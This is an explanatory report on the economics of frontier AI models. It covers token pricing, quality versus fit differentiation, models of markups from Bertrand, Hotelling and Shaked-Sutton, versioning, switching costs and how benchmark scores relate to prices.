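# Quality, Fit and Pricing Power in the Market for Frontier AI Models

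## Background: how AI models are sold and what differentiation means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and responds with text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models at great expense, sell access to them, and release stronger ones several times a year. Their products differ in quality, where buyers agree on which is better, and in fit, where the better choice depends on the buyer. The mix of the two affects whether a company can charge more than it spends on serving a customer, and so whether it can recover the cost of training.

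### What a buyer pays for

Programs use a model through an API, an interface that takes a request and returns the model's reply. The seller charges by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. The rate is higher for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text the customer sends. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens as of November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. A customer who sends 100,000 tokens of documents and gets back a 5,000-token summary pays $1 with Astra and 25 cents with Sol.

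Output costs more than input because it takes more computing. As Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a model reads a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer step by step. Some models also write reasoning tokens, which are working notes that come before the answer, and these cost the most to produce. Text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as standing instructions, costs much less because the seller can store it and avoid processing it again. Astra's rate for stored input, for example, is 40 cents per million tokens, a twentieth of its normal rate. Prices also depend on speed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster costs double, and OpenAI takes 40 percent off eligible requests that can wait eight hours.

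The cost of a job depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as on the price of each token. On OpenAI's rate card for large companies, a model generally has the same token prices at every level of reasoning effort, but more effort can use more tokens. Two models with identical token prices can therefore cost quite different amounts for the same job.

Individuals usually buy a subscription instead, paying a flat fee that covers use up to a limit. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, to companies on Business and Enterprise plans, and through its API and Amazon's cloud (Simon Willison, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The $100 and $200 ChatGPT Pro plans included Astra at no extra charge, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Companies often buy seats, paying a fee for each employee with access. Some of their contracts have since moved towards metering.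 Under OpenAI's token-based Enterprise agreements, for example, token rates replace charges based on the number of messages.

### Who sells it

Providers are the companies that train models and sell access to them. Most of the best-known providers keep their models closed. For example, customers can use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, only through Anthropic or a company under contract with it. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Meta, have published their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the hardware can run these open-weight models.

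This has made room for hosts, companies such as Together AI and Groq that run other people's models and sell the output. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies serving models in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, and most of the newcomers served open-weight models. Sometimes more than twenty companies offered the same model. Hosts of the same model compete on price, speed and reliability, and Nagle and Yue argue in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that the hosts' customers pay for little more than the computing power.

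OpenRouter, the leading marketplace, lets developers call hundreds of models through a single interface and takes 5.5 percent when they buy credit. It can send each call to whichever host is cheapest or fastest at that moment. A router in the full sense also chooses which model answers each request.

Economists rely on OpenRouter because it publishes how many tokens each model processes, while providers keep their own usage data private. But its customers are not typical buyers, because they came to a marketplace to have a choice of models. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter's traffic is just under 1 percent of all paid use of language models.

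### Quality and fit

Two products differ vertically, or in quality, if every buyer would choose the same one when their prices are equal. They differ horizontally, or in fit, if some buyers would choose one and some the other. Breakfast cereal, for which economists have often estimated demand (Benzell and Fradkin, *One LLM to rule them all*), illustrates both. Nobody would choose a stale box over a fresh box of the same brand at the same price, but households would disagree about whether to buy a cereal that stays crisp in milk or one that goes soft.

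AI companies sometimes set equal prices, so the test can be applied to real products. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, Willison pointed out that it cost the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's table of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, covers both models and the later Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 on every test. At equal prices, a buyer who cared only about those scores would always choose Fable 5.2, so the difference between the two versions looks vertical.

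Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each lead on some tests. Astra scored 42.8 percent against Fable's 32.4 on a set of programming tasks and 71.0 against 44.8 on reading charts. Fable led by 61.5 to 52.0 on a test of office work and by 65.6 to 57.2 on a broad academic exam. A software team and a consultancy facing the same price therefore had reason to choose differently. However, the comparison comes from one of the two sellers, and scores are only a stand-in for what people choose. Buyers can also disagree about two versions of the same model. Fradkin mentioned in the podcast that some users still preferred Claude 3.5 to its successor, Claude 3.7.

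Horizontal differences can also arise from features that everybody values, such as speed and accuracy. If one model is faster and another more accurate, a tax lawyer and the maker of a voice assistant may choose different models at equal prices, because they weigh speed and accuracy differently. Benzell, who doubted that models differ much in fit, conceded in the podcast that Fradkin's list of such features (speed, capacity, price, quality) persuaded him more than almost anything else.

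### Fit to a task and taste

The software team and the consultancy prefer different models because they do different work. For the same programming job, they would pick the same model. Their disagreement comes from fit to a task. Model A is better at code, for example, and model B is better at translation. Taste is the difference in preference that remains when the task is the same. Two people ask for the same explanation, and one prefers a page with headings and a table while the other prefers two plain sentences.

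*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) builds this separation into a statistical model of how people choose between two answers. Answers differ in accuracy and in style, which includes length, tone and formatting. The weight a person gives to a feature of style, such as length, is the sum of the average weight across all users, a shift that depends on the prompt, and a personal deviation that stays the same across prompts. The shift captures what the task calls for, and the personal deviation is taste. In the paper's example, a user who usually likes detailed explanations asks for a short one today. The user's past choices reveal the usual preference, and the prompt reveals today's.

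Whether models differ by task or by customers' tastes matters for competition. When they differ by task, a buyer with both code and translations to produce can use the better model for each, which economists call multi-homing. Sellers then compete on quality within each job, so a rival that improves at code can win the coding work. When tastes differ, two customers with identical work can prefer different models, and a seller can't tell from a ranking of models by task which model each customer prefers.

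Buyers may also stay with a model for reasons other than fit. Fradkin (2025) lists branding and the close integration of a model with particular programming tools, and consumers tend to keep whatever they started with. Switching costs, the expense and trouble of changing supplier, can keep customers who would choose a different model if they were starting afresh at equal prices.

### Cost, markup and training

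Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit, here mostly computing time. It excludes training, which a provider pays for once, however many requests the model answers. The markup is the price minus the marginal cost, and pricing power is the ability to charge a markup without losing most buyers.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, reduces the provider's decision to one line. Let F be the cost of training, p the price per unit of use, c the marginal cost, and U all the use that the provider expects to sell over the model's life, discounted to the present. The provider trains the model when

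(p − c) × U ≥ F.

In a hypothetical case where training costs $1 billion and the markup is $2 per million tokens, the provider must sell 500 trillion tokens to recover the training cost, roughly five times what OpenRouter carried in 2025. If competition cuts the markup to 50 cents, the provider must sell 2,000 trillion. If the price falls to marginal cost, the markup is zero and no volume of sales is enough. The provider also has little time to recover the cost, since Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter typically kept its place for only a few months.

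Conventional software costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy. Language models also cost a great deal to develop, but every answer uses chip time and electricity. Providers do not publish the cost per answer. For open-weight models, Nagle and Yue estimate it from the prices hosts charge, reasoning that competition among hosts keeps prices close to cost.

### The question and three positions

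*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, April 2025) describes two possible markets. In one, models are undifferentiated and competition drives prices down to marginal cost. In the other, models vary and customers prefer one provider to another. Early evidence from three model releases on OpenRouter pointed to both vertical differentiation, in overall quality, and horizontal differentiation, in how well a model suits particular buyers. Fradkin thought horizontal differentiation was especially important because better models arrive many times a year and no provider can expect to always have the best one. If buyers differ in what they like, a provider that has fallen behind can still sell a good deal at a markup.

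In *Up the Stack*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the policy researcher Akash Kapur expect the market to be closer to the undifferentiated case, at least for the models themselves. They start from the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics. When two firms sell the same thing, either can win the whole market by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until the price reaches marginal cost. Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI models meet the conditions for this unusually well. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with models that perform alike, hundreds of benchmarks let customers see this, the companies' costs are similar, and switching is easy. They think the shortage of computing capacity that now supports prices is temporary. Selling more would not make up for thin margins either. At a net margin of 5 percent, recovering an investment of $4–8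 trillion over five years would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year.

They are pessimistic only about the models themselves, and think that AI companies can still earn durable profits from products built on top, such as ChatGPT or the programming tool Claude Code, which customers find harder to replace. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, written in July 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans likewise saw "every dynamic" pointing towards models as low-margin infrastructure, though he stressed how unsettled the market was. The idea predates both essays. A Google memo leaked in 2023, titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", warned that open models could quickly copy what the closed ones did.

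Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds that differentiation protects prices, a view in which he has an obvious stake. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared AI models with cloud computing, which he described as a business with three or four large sellers, little differentiation and moderate margins. "Models are more differentiated than cloud," he said. He argued that Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different things, even different types of coding. Patel objected that a provider's margin depends on how good the alternative is, so a company that stopped improving would soon have none. Amodei did not accept that profits need a permanent race. He allowed that models could become commodities if AI systems became able to build AI systems and the skill spread to everyone, but he thought this would turn the rest of the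 economy into a commodity business too.

Others emphasize the cost of entry. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find economies of scale and scope that may push the market towards concentration, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. Amodei combines this view with his own and expects three or perhaps four firms. He imagines a newcomer with $100 billion to spend, which stays out because it would also need the incumbents' expertise and because its entry would lower the profits it hoped to earn. Having few firms does not guarantee a markup, since in Bertrand's model two sellers of identical products are enough to drive the price down to marginal cost. The argument is that firms that cannot recover their training costs will leave or never enter, until those that remain can charge enough to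 stay in business.

The evidence so far partly supports both sides of that argument. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models grew exponentially from 2020 to 2026, but that OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 percent in the three years to early 2026 and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. The combined share of the four largest sellers fell from about 95 percent to 81 percent.

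## How quality gaps and differing tastes let a seller price above cost

Narayanan and Kapur's forecast of thin margins starts from Bertrand's model of undercutting. If a million tokens cost $2 to serve and two providers sell identical models at $5, the first to charge $4.90 wins the other's customers and nearly doubles its profit. The two keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $2.

Prices can also stay above cost without differentiation. If one provider's cost is $2 and its rival's is $3, the lower-cost provider can keep every customer by charging just under $3. A chip shortage also weakens the incentive to undercut, because a provider without spare capacity can't serve the customers it would win. But Narayanan and Kapur think that the leading companies have similar costs and that the shortage will pass, which leaves differentiation as the way to keep prices above cost. Barigozzi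 and Ma (2018) describe using differentiation to soften price competition as a basic principle of industrial organization, the economics of how firms compete.

Differentiation changes how many customers a seller loses when it raises its price. A one-dollar increase earns an extra dollar from each customer who stays and forfeits the markup on each who leaves. A seller that maximizes profit stops where the two balance:

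markup = sales ÷ sales lost per dollar of price increase.

A provider with 100 customers that would lose 25 of them for each extra dollar charges a markup of $4 (100 divided by 25). When products are identical, even the smallest price increase would lose every customer, so the markup is zero.

### Buyers who agree on quality but value it differently

In a vertically differentiated market, everyone ranks the products the same way, but some buyers still choose the worse one. Gabszewicz and Thisse (1986), in *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products*, attribute this to lower incomes or weaker preferences for quality. A law firm will pay a lot for a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes, but a student who wants recipe ideas will not.

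In the simplest model, each buyer has a taste for quality, the number of dollars they would pay for one more point of quality. Tastes are spread evenly from L, for the least demanding buyer, to H, for the most demanding. Two sellers have the same marginal cost, and every buyer chooses one of them. If the better AI model leads by two points, a buyer with a taste of 1 would pay $2 extra for it, and a buyer with a taste of 3 would pay $6 extra.

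Schmutzler (2025), in *Hotelling Meets Shaked and Sutton*, derives the prices of two competing sellers from their costs and from the extra amounts that the buyers at the two extremes would pay for one product over the other. Here those amounts are gap × L and gap × H, and with equal costs the formulas become

better seller's markup = gap × (2H − L) / 3

worse seller's markup = gap × (H − 2L) / 3.

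With L = 1, H = 3 and a quality gap of 2, the better seller charges $3.33 above cost and the worse one $0.67. Buyers whose taste exceeds 1.33, five-sixths of the total, will pay the $2.67 difference. The balancing rule gives the same markup for the better seller. The extra amounts buyers would pay for the better product are spread evenly from $2 to $6, so each dollar added to its price drives away a quarter of all buyers, and five-sixths divided by a quarter is 3.33.

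If the gap halves to one point, both markups halve, to $1.67 and $0.33. Each seller keeps its share of the buyers, but the extra amount buyers will pay for the better model now ranges from $1 to $3, so raising a price by a dollar drives away half of all buyers instead of a quarter. At a gap of zero, the products are identical and both prices fall to cost.

The worse seller therefore gains when its rival pulls further ahead. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, proved this for a closely related model in which buyers differ in income. A wider gap lets the better seller charge demanding buyers more, which leaves the worse seller room to raise its own price. Equal quality would eliminate both markups, so the worse seller does best when its quality is some distance behind. It still earns much less than its rival: if each of 100 buyers uses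 a million tokens, the better seller in the example earns $278 and the worse one $11.

The worse seller also needs buyers whose tastes vary enough. If H is no more than twice L, it attracts no customers even when it prices at cost. The better seller then serves everyone at a markup of gap × L, the most the least demanding buyer will pay for the extra quality.

### Buyers who disagree about which product is better

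Hotelling's 1929 model places two sellers at opposite ends of a street, with buyers living all along it. In comparing the sellers, each buyer adds the trouble of the walk to the price. *Product Differentiation* (Bokhari, 2021) explains that the walk can also stand for the displeasure of using a product that differs from one's ideal. With language models, one end of the street might represent short, plain answers and the other long, structured ones. The strength of taste, t, is the extra amount a buyer at one end would pay for the nearer product when both are equally good.

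Now suppose that one model is also better, and that every buyer would pay the same D dollars for its extra quality. Schmutzler's formulas then give

leader's price = c + t + D/3

follower's price = c + t − D/3

leader's share of buyers = 1/2 + D/(6t),

where c is the marginal cost that both sellers face. The formulas hold while D is below 3t. Beyond that point the leader takes the whole market.

When a quality lead is worth $3 to buyers, the leader raises its price by only $1, and the follower lowers its own by $1 to make up for its weaker model. Buyers keep the remaining $1 of value, which leads some of them to switch to the leader. Four cases, all with a marginal cost of $2 per million tokens, show the effects of taste and quality separately and together.

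| Taste (t) | Quality lead (D) | Leader's price | Follower's price | Leader's share | Profit per 100 buyers, leader and follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3 | $6 | $4 | two-thirds | $267 and $67 |
| $3 | none | $5 | $5 | half | $150 each |
| none | $3 | $5 | $2 | all | $300 and nothing |
| none | none | $2 | $2 | undetermined | nothing |

The bottom row is Bertrand's case. In the row above it, the leader can charge up to $5 because the follower's model, priced at $2, is worth $3 less to buyers. The follower can't go any lower and sells nothing. When tastes differ, two equally good models both sell at $5, and a follower with a clearly weaker model still earns a $2 markup on a third of the buyers.

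The top row also shows a weakness of the equal-price test. At equal prices every buyer would choose the leader, except the follower's most devoted customer, who would be indifferent. The test therefore classifies the market as vertically differentiated, yet the follower has pricing power because buyers differ widely in how much they prefer the leader. In Schmutzler's model with equal costs, the two markups always add up to the difference between the strongest and weakest preferences for the leader, however the test classifies the market. The sum is $6 in the top row and $4 in the example of the law firm and the student.

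*Second-degree Price Discrimination* (Ghili, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025), which studies how one seller prices two versions, proposes a measure based on this test, the ratio of demand for the two versions at equal prices. A ratio near zero indicates a mostly vertical difference, and a ratio near one indicates a mostly horizontal difference. The top row would count as purely vertical on this measure. To find the tastes that support the follower, a researcher would also have to see what happens when prices change.

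Sellers can choose how different to be. Bokhari analyzes a version of Hotelling's model in which two sellers choose where to locate on a street. If prices are fixed, both move to the middle, where they reach the most buyers. If they also set prices, and the inconvenience of walking rises with the square of the distance, they move to opposite ends because prices fall when they are close together. Two sellers who each stand a quarter of the way in from opposite ends charge half the markup of two sellers at the ends. A provider that gives its model a style close to its rival's may therefore appeal to more people but earn less from each.

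### What rapid progress does to markups

Suppose two providers release new models, and buyers value each one $10 more than the model it replaces. The quality lead D has not changed, so prices stay the same and buyers get all of the benefit. In the vertical model, too, markups depend on the quality gap between the models and not on how good they are. An industry can therefore improve quickly without its sellers earning more on each token.

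When a rival matches the leader's quality, the leader loses the part of its markup that comes from D. If tastes differ as in the table, the leader's price falls from $6 to $5 and the rival's rises from $4 to $5. If tastes don't differ, the leader's price falls from $5 to $2 and its markup disappears.

Fradkin argued that horizontal differentiation matters especially because no provider can expect to lead all the time. Suppose that two providers are each ahead by $3 half of the time. If buyers' tastes differ, each provider earns $267 per 100 buyers when ahead and $67 when behind, an average of $167. If tastes don't differ, each earns $300 when ahead and nothing when behind, an average of $150. This example supports Fradkin's argument, but leads of that size can pay for a good deal of training even without differing tastes, provided that the company can survive the periods when it earns nothing.

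Differing tastes make a much larger difference when quality leads are small. If each new model is worth only $1 more than the rival's, each provider still earns an average of $152 when tastes differ, compared with $50 when they don't. Markups that depend on quality leads are therefore most at risk in a market where several companies stay close at the frontier, which is how Narayanan and Kapur describe the present one.

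Combining the two models gives a more complete account of the provider that has fallen behind. If the buyers who care most about quality also tend to like the leader's style, Schmutzler's formulas give

follower's markup = t + gap × (H − 2L) / 3.

A wider quality gap helps the trailing provider, which can specialize in undemanding customers, if buyers value quality very differently (H is more than twice L), but hurts it if they value quality about equally. In both cases, this second term vanishes as the gap closes, leaving only t. Differing tastes are therefore the only source of markup here that the trailing provider keeps whether or not it catches up.

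### Elasticities and the logit markup

Researchers can't observe t or D directly, so they usually estimate how sales respond to prices. The own-price elasticity is the percentage change in a product's sales when its own price rises by one percent. Dividing the balancing rule by the price turns it into the Lerner rule, which links the elasticity to the markup:

markup ÷ price = 1 ÷ size of the elasticity.

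If a 1 percent price rise reduces a provider's sales by 2 percent (an elasticity of −2), the markup is half of the price, so a model that costs $2 to serve sells for $4. At an elasticity of −5, the markup is a fifth of the price, and the same model sells for $2.50.

The rule assumes that the seller maximizes its current profit. Such a seller would never choose a price at which the elasticity is smaller than one in size, because raising the price would increase revenue and reduce the cost of serving customers. A provider whose measured elasticity is that small may be keeping its price low to attract users. The measurement may also leave out part of the response. Fradkin distinguishes short-run responses from responses to lasting price changes, and customers who need time to test and install another model will react more to a lasting change.

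Studies of demand for AI models often use a logit model. It gives each option a score in units called logits and converts differences between scores into probabilities. An option that scores one logit higher than another wins about 73 percent of choices between the two. If each extra dollar of price subtracts *a* logits from the score, a provider with a share *s* of the choices charges

markup = 1 / (a(1 − s)).

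With *a* at 0.5, a provider with half of the market charges a markup of $4, one with a fifth charges $2.50, and one with a twentieth charges about $2.11. A better model raises its provider's share and therefore its markup. If a provider falls far behind, its markup shrinks towards 1/*a*, here $2, but never falls below it. 1/*a* plays much the same role as *t* in Hotelling's model.

However, the floor comes partly from an assumption. The logit model gives each buyer a separate, random liking for every product, so even a weak AI model or a new entrant always attracts some buyers. An estimate of *a* can show how high the floor is under that assumption, but not whether it would hold if many similar AI models were competing.

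Perloff and Salop's *Equilibrium with Product Differentiation* (1985) uses a more general model of tastes and finds that, with certain types of demand, entry can eliminate markups even though products remain differentiated. *Distributional Competition* (2026) identifies a separate reason why markups might last. In its model, firms choose both a price and how much to spend on quality. Markups persist in a crowded market unless producing the best outcomes on offer costs almost no more, at the margin, than producing the worst.

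### How many sellers a market can support

Shaked and Sutton's model limits how many sellers can have customers. If the richest buyer's income is between two and four times the poorest buyer's, exactly two sellers have customers. Suppose incomes run from 1 to 3. The best seller's most profitable price always attracts buyers down to some income below 1.5, half of the maximum. The second-best seller's price attracts buyers down to less than half of that income, below 0.75, which is less than the poorest buyer earns. A third seller, with a worse product, finds no customers even if it gives the product away. The required ratio of highest to lowest income doubles with each additional seller, so a third can survive only if the ratio is above four, and a fourth only if it is above eight.

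The third seller could try to match the best product instead. In Shaked and Sutton's model, sellers decide whether to enter, then how good to make their products, and finally what to charge. If three enter, at least two offer the highest possible quality, and competition between them drives their price down to cost. Any seller with a worse product sells nothing. All three lose what they paid to enter, so a third seller that foresees this stays out.

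The AI market has far more than two sellers. Some may leave, but Shaked and Sutton's model also omits two things that help more than two survive. One is taste, which in Hotelling's model lets a seller attract buyers who like its style even when its quality is lower. The other is the cost of serving buyers, which Shaked and Sutton set at zero.

Weaker models often need less computing, and Schmutzler's formulas account for the difference in cost. If buyers' tastes for quality run from 2 to 3 and the quality gap is two points, the weaker model sells nothing when costs are equal. If it costs $3 less to serve, it sells to a sixth of the buyers at a markup of about $0.33. Small, cheap models can therefore sell even when all buyers agree that they are worse.

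Sutton later developed the role of sunk costs, which a firm can't recover by leaving the market. When technology fixes the cost of entry, a larger market can support more sellers. But when firms can spend more to improve quality, a larger market also makes a quality lead more valuable, so sellers spend more and the number that can cover their costs need not rise. Training a language model is a sunk cost of this second kind, since a provider can nearly always spend more to get a better model. Amodei expects only three or four companies to remain, for similar reasons.

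*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models how much a provider with no rivals would spend on training. Each customer starts paying once the model is good enough for their work, so a better model attracts more customers and commands a higher price. As long as the provider is limited by computing power rather than data, its most profitable training budget rises when chips become more efficient. Better chips make a given model cheaper to train, but they also make it worthwhile to train a bigger one, so the cost of staying at the frontier does not fall.

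Under the model's baseline assumption about demand, training budgets have grown faster than is profitable. Recent spending makes sense in the model only if the price buyers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality. Rivalry could explain some of the excess, because a provider with competitors gains customers by moving ahead and loses them by falling behind, which gives it a reason to spend that a monopolist lacks.

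### One provider's cheap and expensive models

Most providers sell several models, from small and cheap to large and expensive, a practice economists call versioning. The standard explanation comes from a 1978 paper by the economists Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen. A seller that can't tell which customers would pay a lot offers several levels of quality and lets customers sort themselves.

Suppose that a provider serves equal numbers of hobbyists and banks. Its small model costs $1 per million tokens to serve and its large model costs $2. A hobbyist would pay up to $3 for the small model or $5 for the large one. A bank would pay up to $4 for the small model or $12 for the large one. Dunaway (2017), in *Vertical Differentiation*, explains how to price versions using two constraints. The participation constraint is that the hobbyist must find the small model worth its price, so that price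 can't exceed $3. The incentive constraint is that the bank must not prefer the small model. The bank would gain $1 by buying the small model at $3, so the provider can charge at most $11 for the large one to leave the bank at least as well off.

For each pair of one hobbyist and one bank, the provider earns $2 on the small model and $9 on the large one. That $11 total is more than the $10 it would earn by selling only the large model to banks at $12.

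Now suppose the small model improves, so that it is worth $4 to a hobbyist and $8 to a bank. At a price of $4, it would leave the bank $4 better off, so the provider would have to cut the large model's price to $8. The provider's profit would fall to $9, and it would do better to withdraw the small model and sell only the large one again. But withdrawing it would not keep the large model's price up if a competing host sold an equally good open-weight model at its cost of $1. The bank could gain $7 by using that model, so the provider could charge it at most $5 for the large one. A strong cheap model therefore holds down the price of expensive ones, even for customers who never use it.

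Offering several versions of a product raises profit only when customers' preferences follow the right pattern. Ghili and colleagues find that a seller gains by charging more for a premium version when the customers who value the product most overall also value the premium feature most. If those customers care less about the feature, and the versions differ mainly in quality, the seller does better to offer only the superior version. Where the versions differ mainly in fit, the seller may even charge more for the one that fewer people like, because those people particularly want it. Ghili and colleagues tested their method on an airline's seat-selection fees, so their results don't directly show which pattern holds for AI.

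Language models complicate pricing because one customer may use them for many tasks of different value. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about how tokens produce value, a single number can summarize all of a customer's tasks. The provider then needs to sort customers only by their overall demand for computing.

In their theory, the provider earns the most by selling a budget that the customer can spend freely on different kinds of tokens, each priced at marginal cost. The provider profits from the price of the budget, so it has no reason to distort the customer's choice between, say, a long prompt and a long answer. For example, a subscription might charge $20 a month for an allowance that costs $12 to serve.

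Smolin explains in *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics, that a provider can sell a fixed amount of credit, give a lower rate to customers who commit to a minimum spend, or combine a flat fee with a charge for use. Heavy users pay more in total but often less per token. The subscription plans of Anthropic and OpenAI broadly follow this pattern.

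Developers mostly pay a plain rate per token, and Smolin takes this as a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of immediate profit. This is weak evidence on its own, because a plain rate can be close to cost or far above it. Providers might also choose a plain rate because developers could get around a more elaborate scheme by buying in bulk and reselling.

Competition from open-weight models lowers a premium provider's prices unevenly. In Smolin's account, customers with low-value uses take the cheaper alternative and those with the highest-value uses stay with the premium model. The provider cuts prices mainly for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between models. A cheap rival can therefore limit a markup without winning many sales. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about China, where industry reports describe prices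 as "anchored by DeepSeek" even for customers who never moved to DeepSeek's models.

### Switching costs and multi-homing

The pricing models so far describe a single round, in which buyers start afresh and choose one product. Real customers have usually built something around the AI model they already use. Suppose serving costs $2 per million tokens, and changing provider costs a customer another $1 per million tokens in rewritten prompts and retesting. A provider can then charge an existing customer up to $3, since switching to a rival at $2 would save nothing. But if rivals foresee that extra dollar, they will compete for new customers by offering a first-year price of $1, and over two years the customer will pay an average of $2, the same as the cost of serving them.

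Switching costs can raise the prices that existing customers pay without raising overall profits. They also make prices harder to interpret, because a provider with many new customers may charge less than its cost and still expect to profit later. If competition for new customers is weak, the provider can earn the later markup without first offering a low introductory price.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) applies this reasoning to a developer that licenses its model to a business and will face a competitor in the next period. A low initial fee leads the business to use the model more and gain experience specific to it, which makes the business more likely to stay when the competitor arrives. Making the model more open makes the business less likely to stay, because the competitor becomes more attractive.

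Switching providers does not necessarily get easier as tokens become cheaper. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes that providers still use different formats for calling outside tools, so customers need adapters to switch. Contracts can also make switching harder. Cloud companies give discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years, and according to *Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating in 2023 over concerns that such deals lock customers in. The paper also offers a more innocent explanation, that committed spending suits customers such as start-ups, for whom paying upfront is especially costly.

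Multi-homing, or using several providers at once, weakens a provider's pricing power because customers can easily shift work between providers. *Markets for Models* (2025) analyzes a buyer who can combine the models of several firms. In this setting, each firm's price leaves the buyer indifferent between keeping that firm's model and dropping it, so the firm earns the value its model adds to the others.

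Suppose model A alone is worth $10 to a buyer, model B alone is worth $9, the pair is worth $12, and supplying either one costs nothing. A can charge $3, because without it the buyer would have $9 of value instead of $12, and B can charge $2. B earns money despite being worse overall because it does something that A doesn't. If B improves by becoming a copy of A, each is worth $10 alone and the pair is also worth $10, so neither adds anything to the other and both prices fall to zero.

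## How benchmark scores relate to prices and usage

If buyers cared only about quality, and benchmarks measured it well, a model's score would largely predict its price and how many people used it. Where scores predict these poorly, different models may suit different buyers, but the models may also differ in cost or in kinds of quality that the tests don't cover. Economists have compared scores with records of what buyers chose, from which they can infer what buyers value (their revealed preference).

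### Two records of what buyers choose

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter's public pages, for which Demirer and colleagues have daily data from January 2025. The pages list token counts and each host's price and speed for every model, but not individual requests. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, used records of individual requests without their text. To learn what customers use models for, OpenRouter runs up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25 percent of prompts through a Google text classifier, which assigns a topic such as programming or translation. It does this only for customers who agree to share data in return for a discount.

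These customers are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies. In late 2025, programming made up nearly half of the tokens, while roleplay (conversations with invented characters) and technology made up about 15 percent each. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), agents (programs that call a model many times to finish one task) sent 79 percent of tokens by November 2026, up from 19 percent a year earlier.

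Microsoft's records show how much each company uses each model every day on its cloud, Azure, whose customers are probably larger and better established than OpenRouter's. Azure processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter did in the whole year. But in the period that Demirer and colleagues study, July 2023 to June 2025, the only widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's, so the data can show how a company divides its work among those models but not whether it would prefer Claude or Gemini. Demirer and colleagues' 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* draws on OpenRouter and keeps the main findings on prices.

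### How the Intelligence Index works

Demirer and colleagues measure quality with the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In their data, the index combined eight tests, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming problems and questions about long documents. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the exact choice of tests probably mattered little. The scores cover about half of the models on OpenRouter but 87 percent of the tokens.

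The index has no natural unit, so going from 20 to 21 may be a different improvement, in difficulty or usefulness, from going from 60 to 61. This is because the current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions, has a weight of 10 percent, so a model gains one index point by answering 100 more of them correctly. AA-Briefcase, which sets long office projects, has a weight of 15 percent, so a model gains one index point by raising its rating on that test, which is based partly on head-to-head comparisons, by about 133. A consultancy would value those two gains very differently.

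Tests also stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced three of them, which The Decoder lists as AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro. The highest index score fell from 73 to 50, as VentureBeat reported, although no model had become worse. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed another saturated test and doubled the weight of private test questions to 40 percent to make the results harder for providers to game. Of the eight tests in the 2025 index, only Humanity's Last Exam remains, in a refined form. An estimate of what one point is worth therefore applies only to the version of the index it was based on.

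### What a point is worth

Demirer and colleagues compared the scores of 152 models in December 2025 with their prices per million input tokens. A model that scored one point higher typically cost about 3.9 percent more. The differences compound, so a model that scored ten points higher typically cost about 1.48 times as much (e^0.39), with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 1.8 times.

The score alone accounts for only 10 percent of the variation in log prices. The researchers then added other facts about each model: whether its weights are open, whether it can write reasoning tokens, how long a text it accepts, how old it is and which company made it.

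| What the comparison takes into account | Price rise per index point | Open-weight discount | Variation in price explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 3.9% | not estimated | 10% |
| Also open weights, reasoning and text length | 2.9% | 91% | 42% |
| Also the model's age | 4.0% | 89% | 46% |
| Also the provider | 5.2% | 87% | 59% |
| Also a different effect of score for older models | 4.7% | 85% | 61% |

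A ten-point higher score goes with a price 1.3 to 1.7 times as high, depending on the controls. More surprisingly, much of the variation in price remains unexplained. At almost any score, the most expensive model could cost up to a hundred times as much as the cheapest, and some expensive models still had users.

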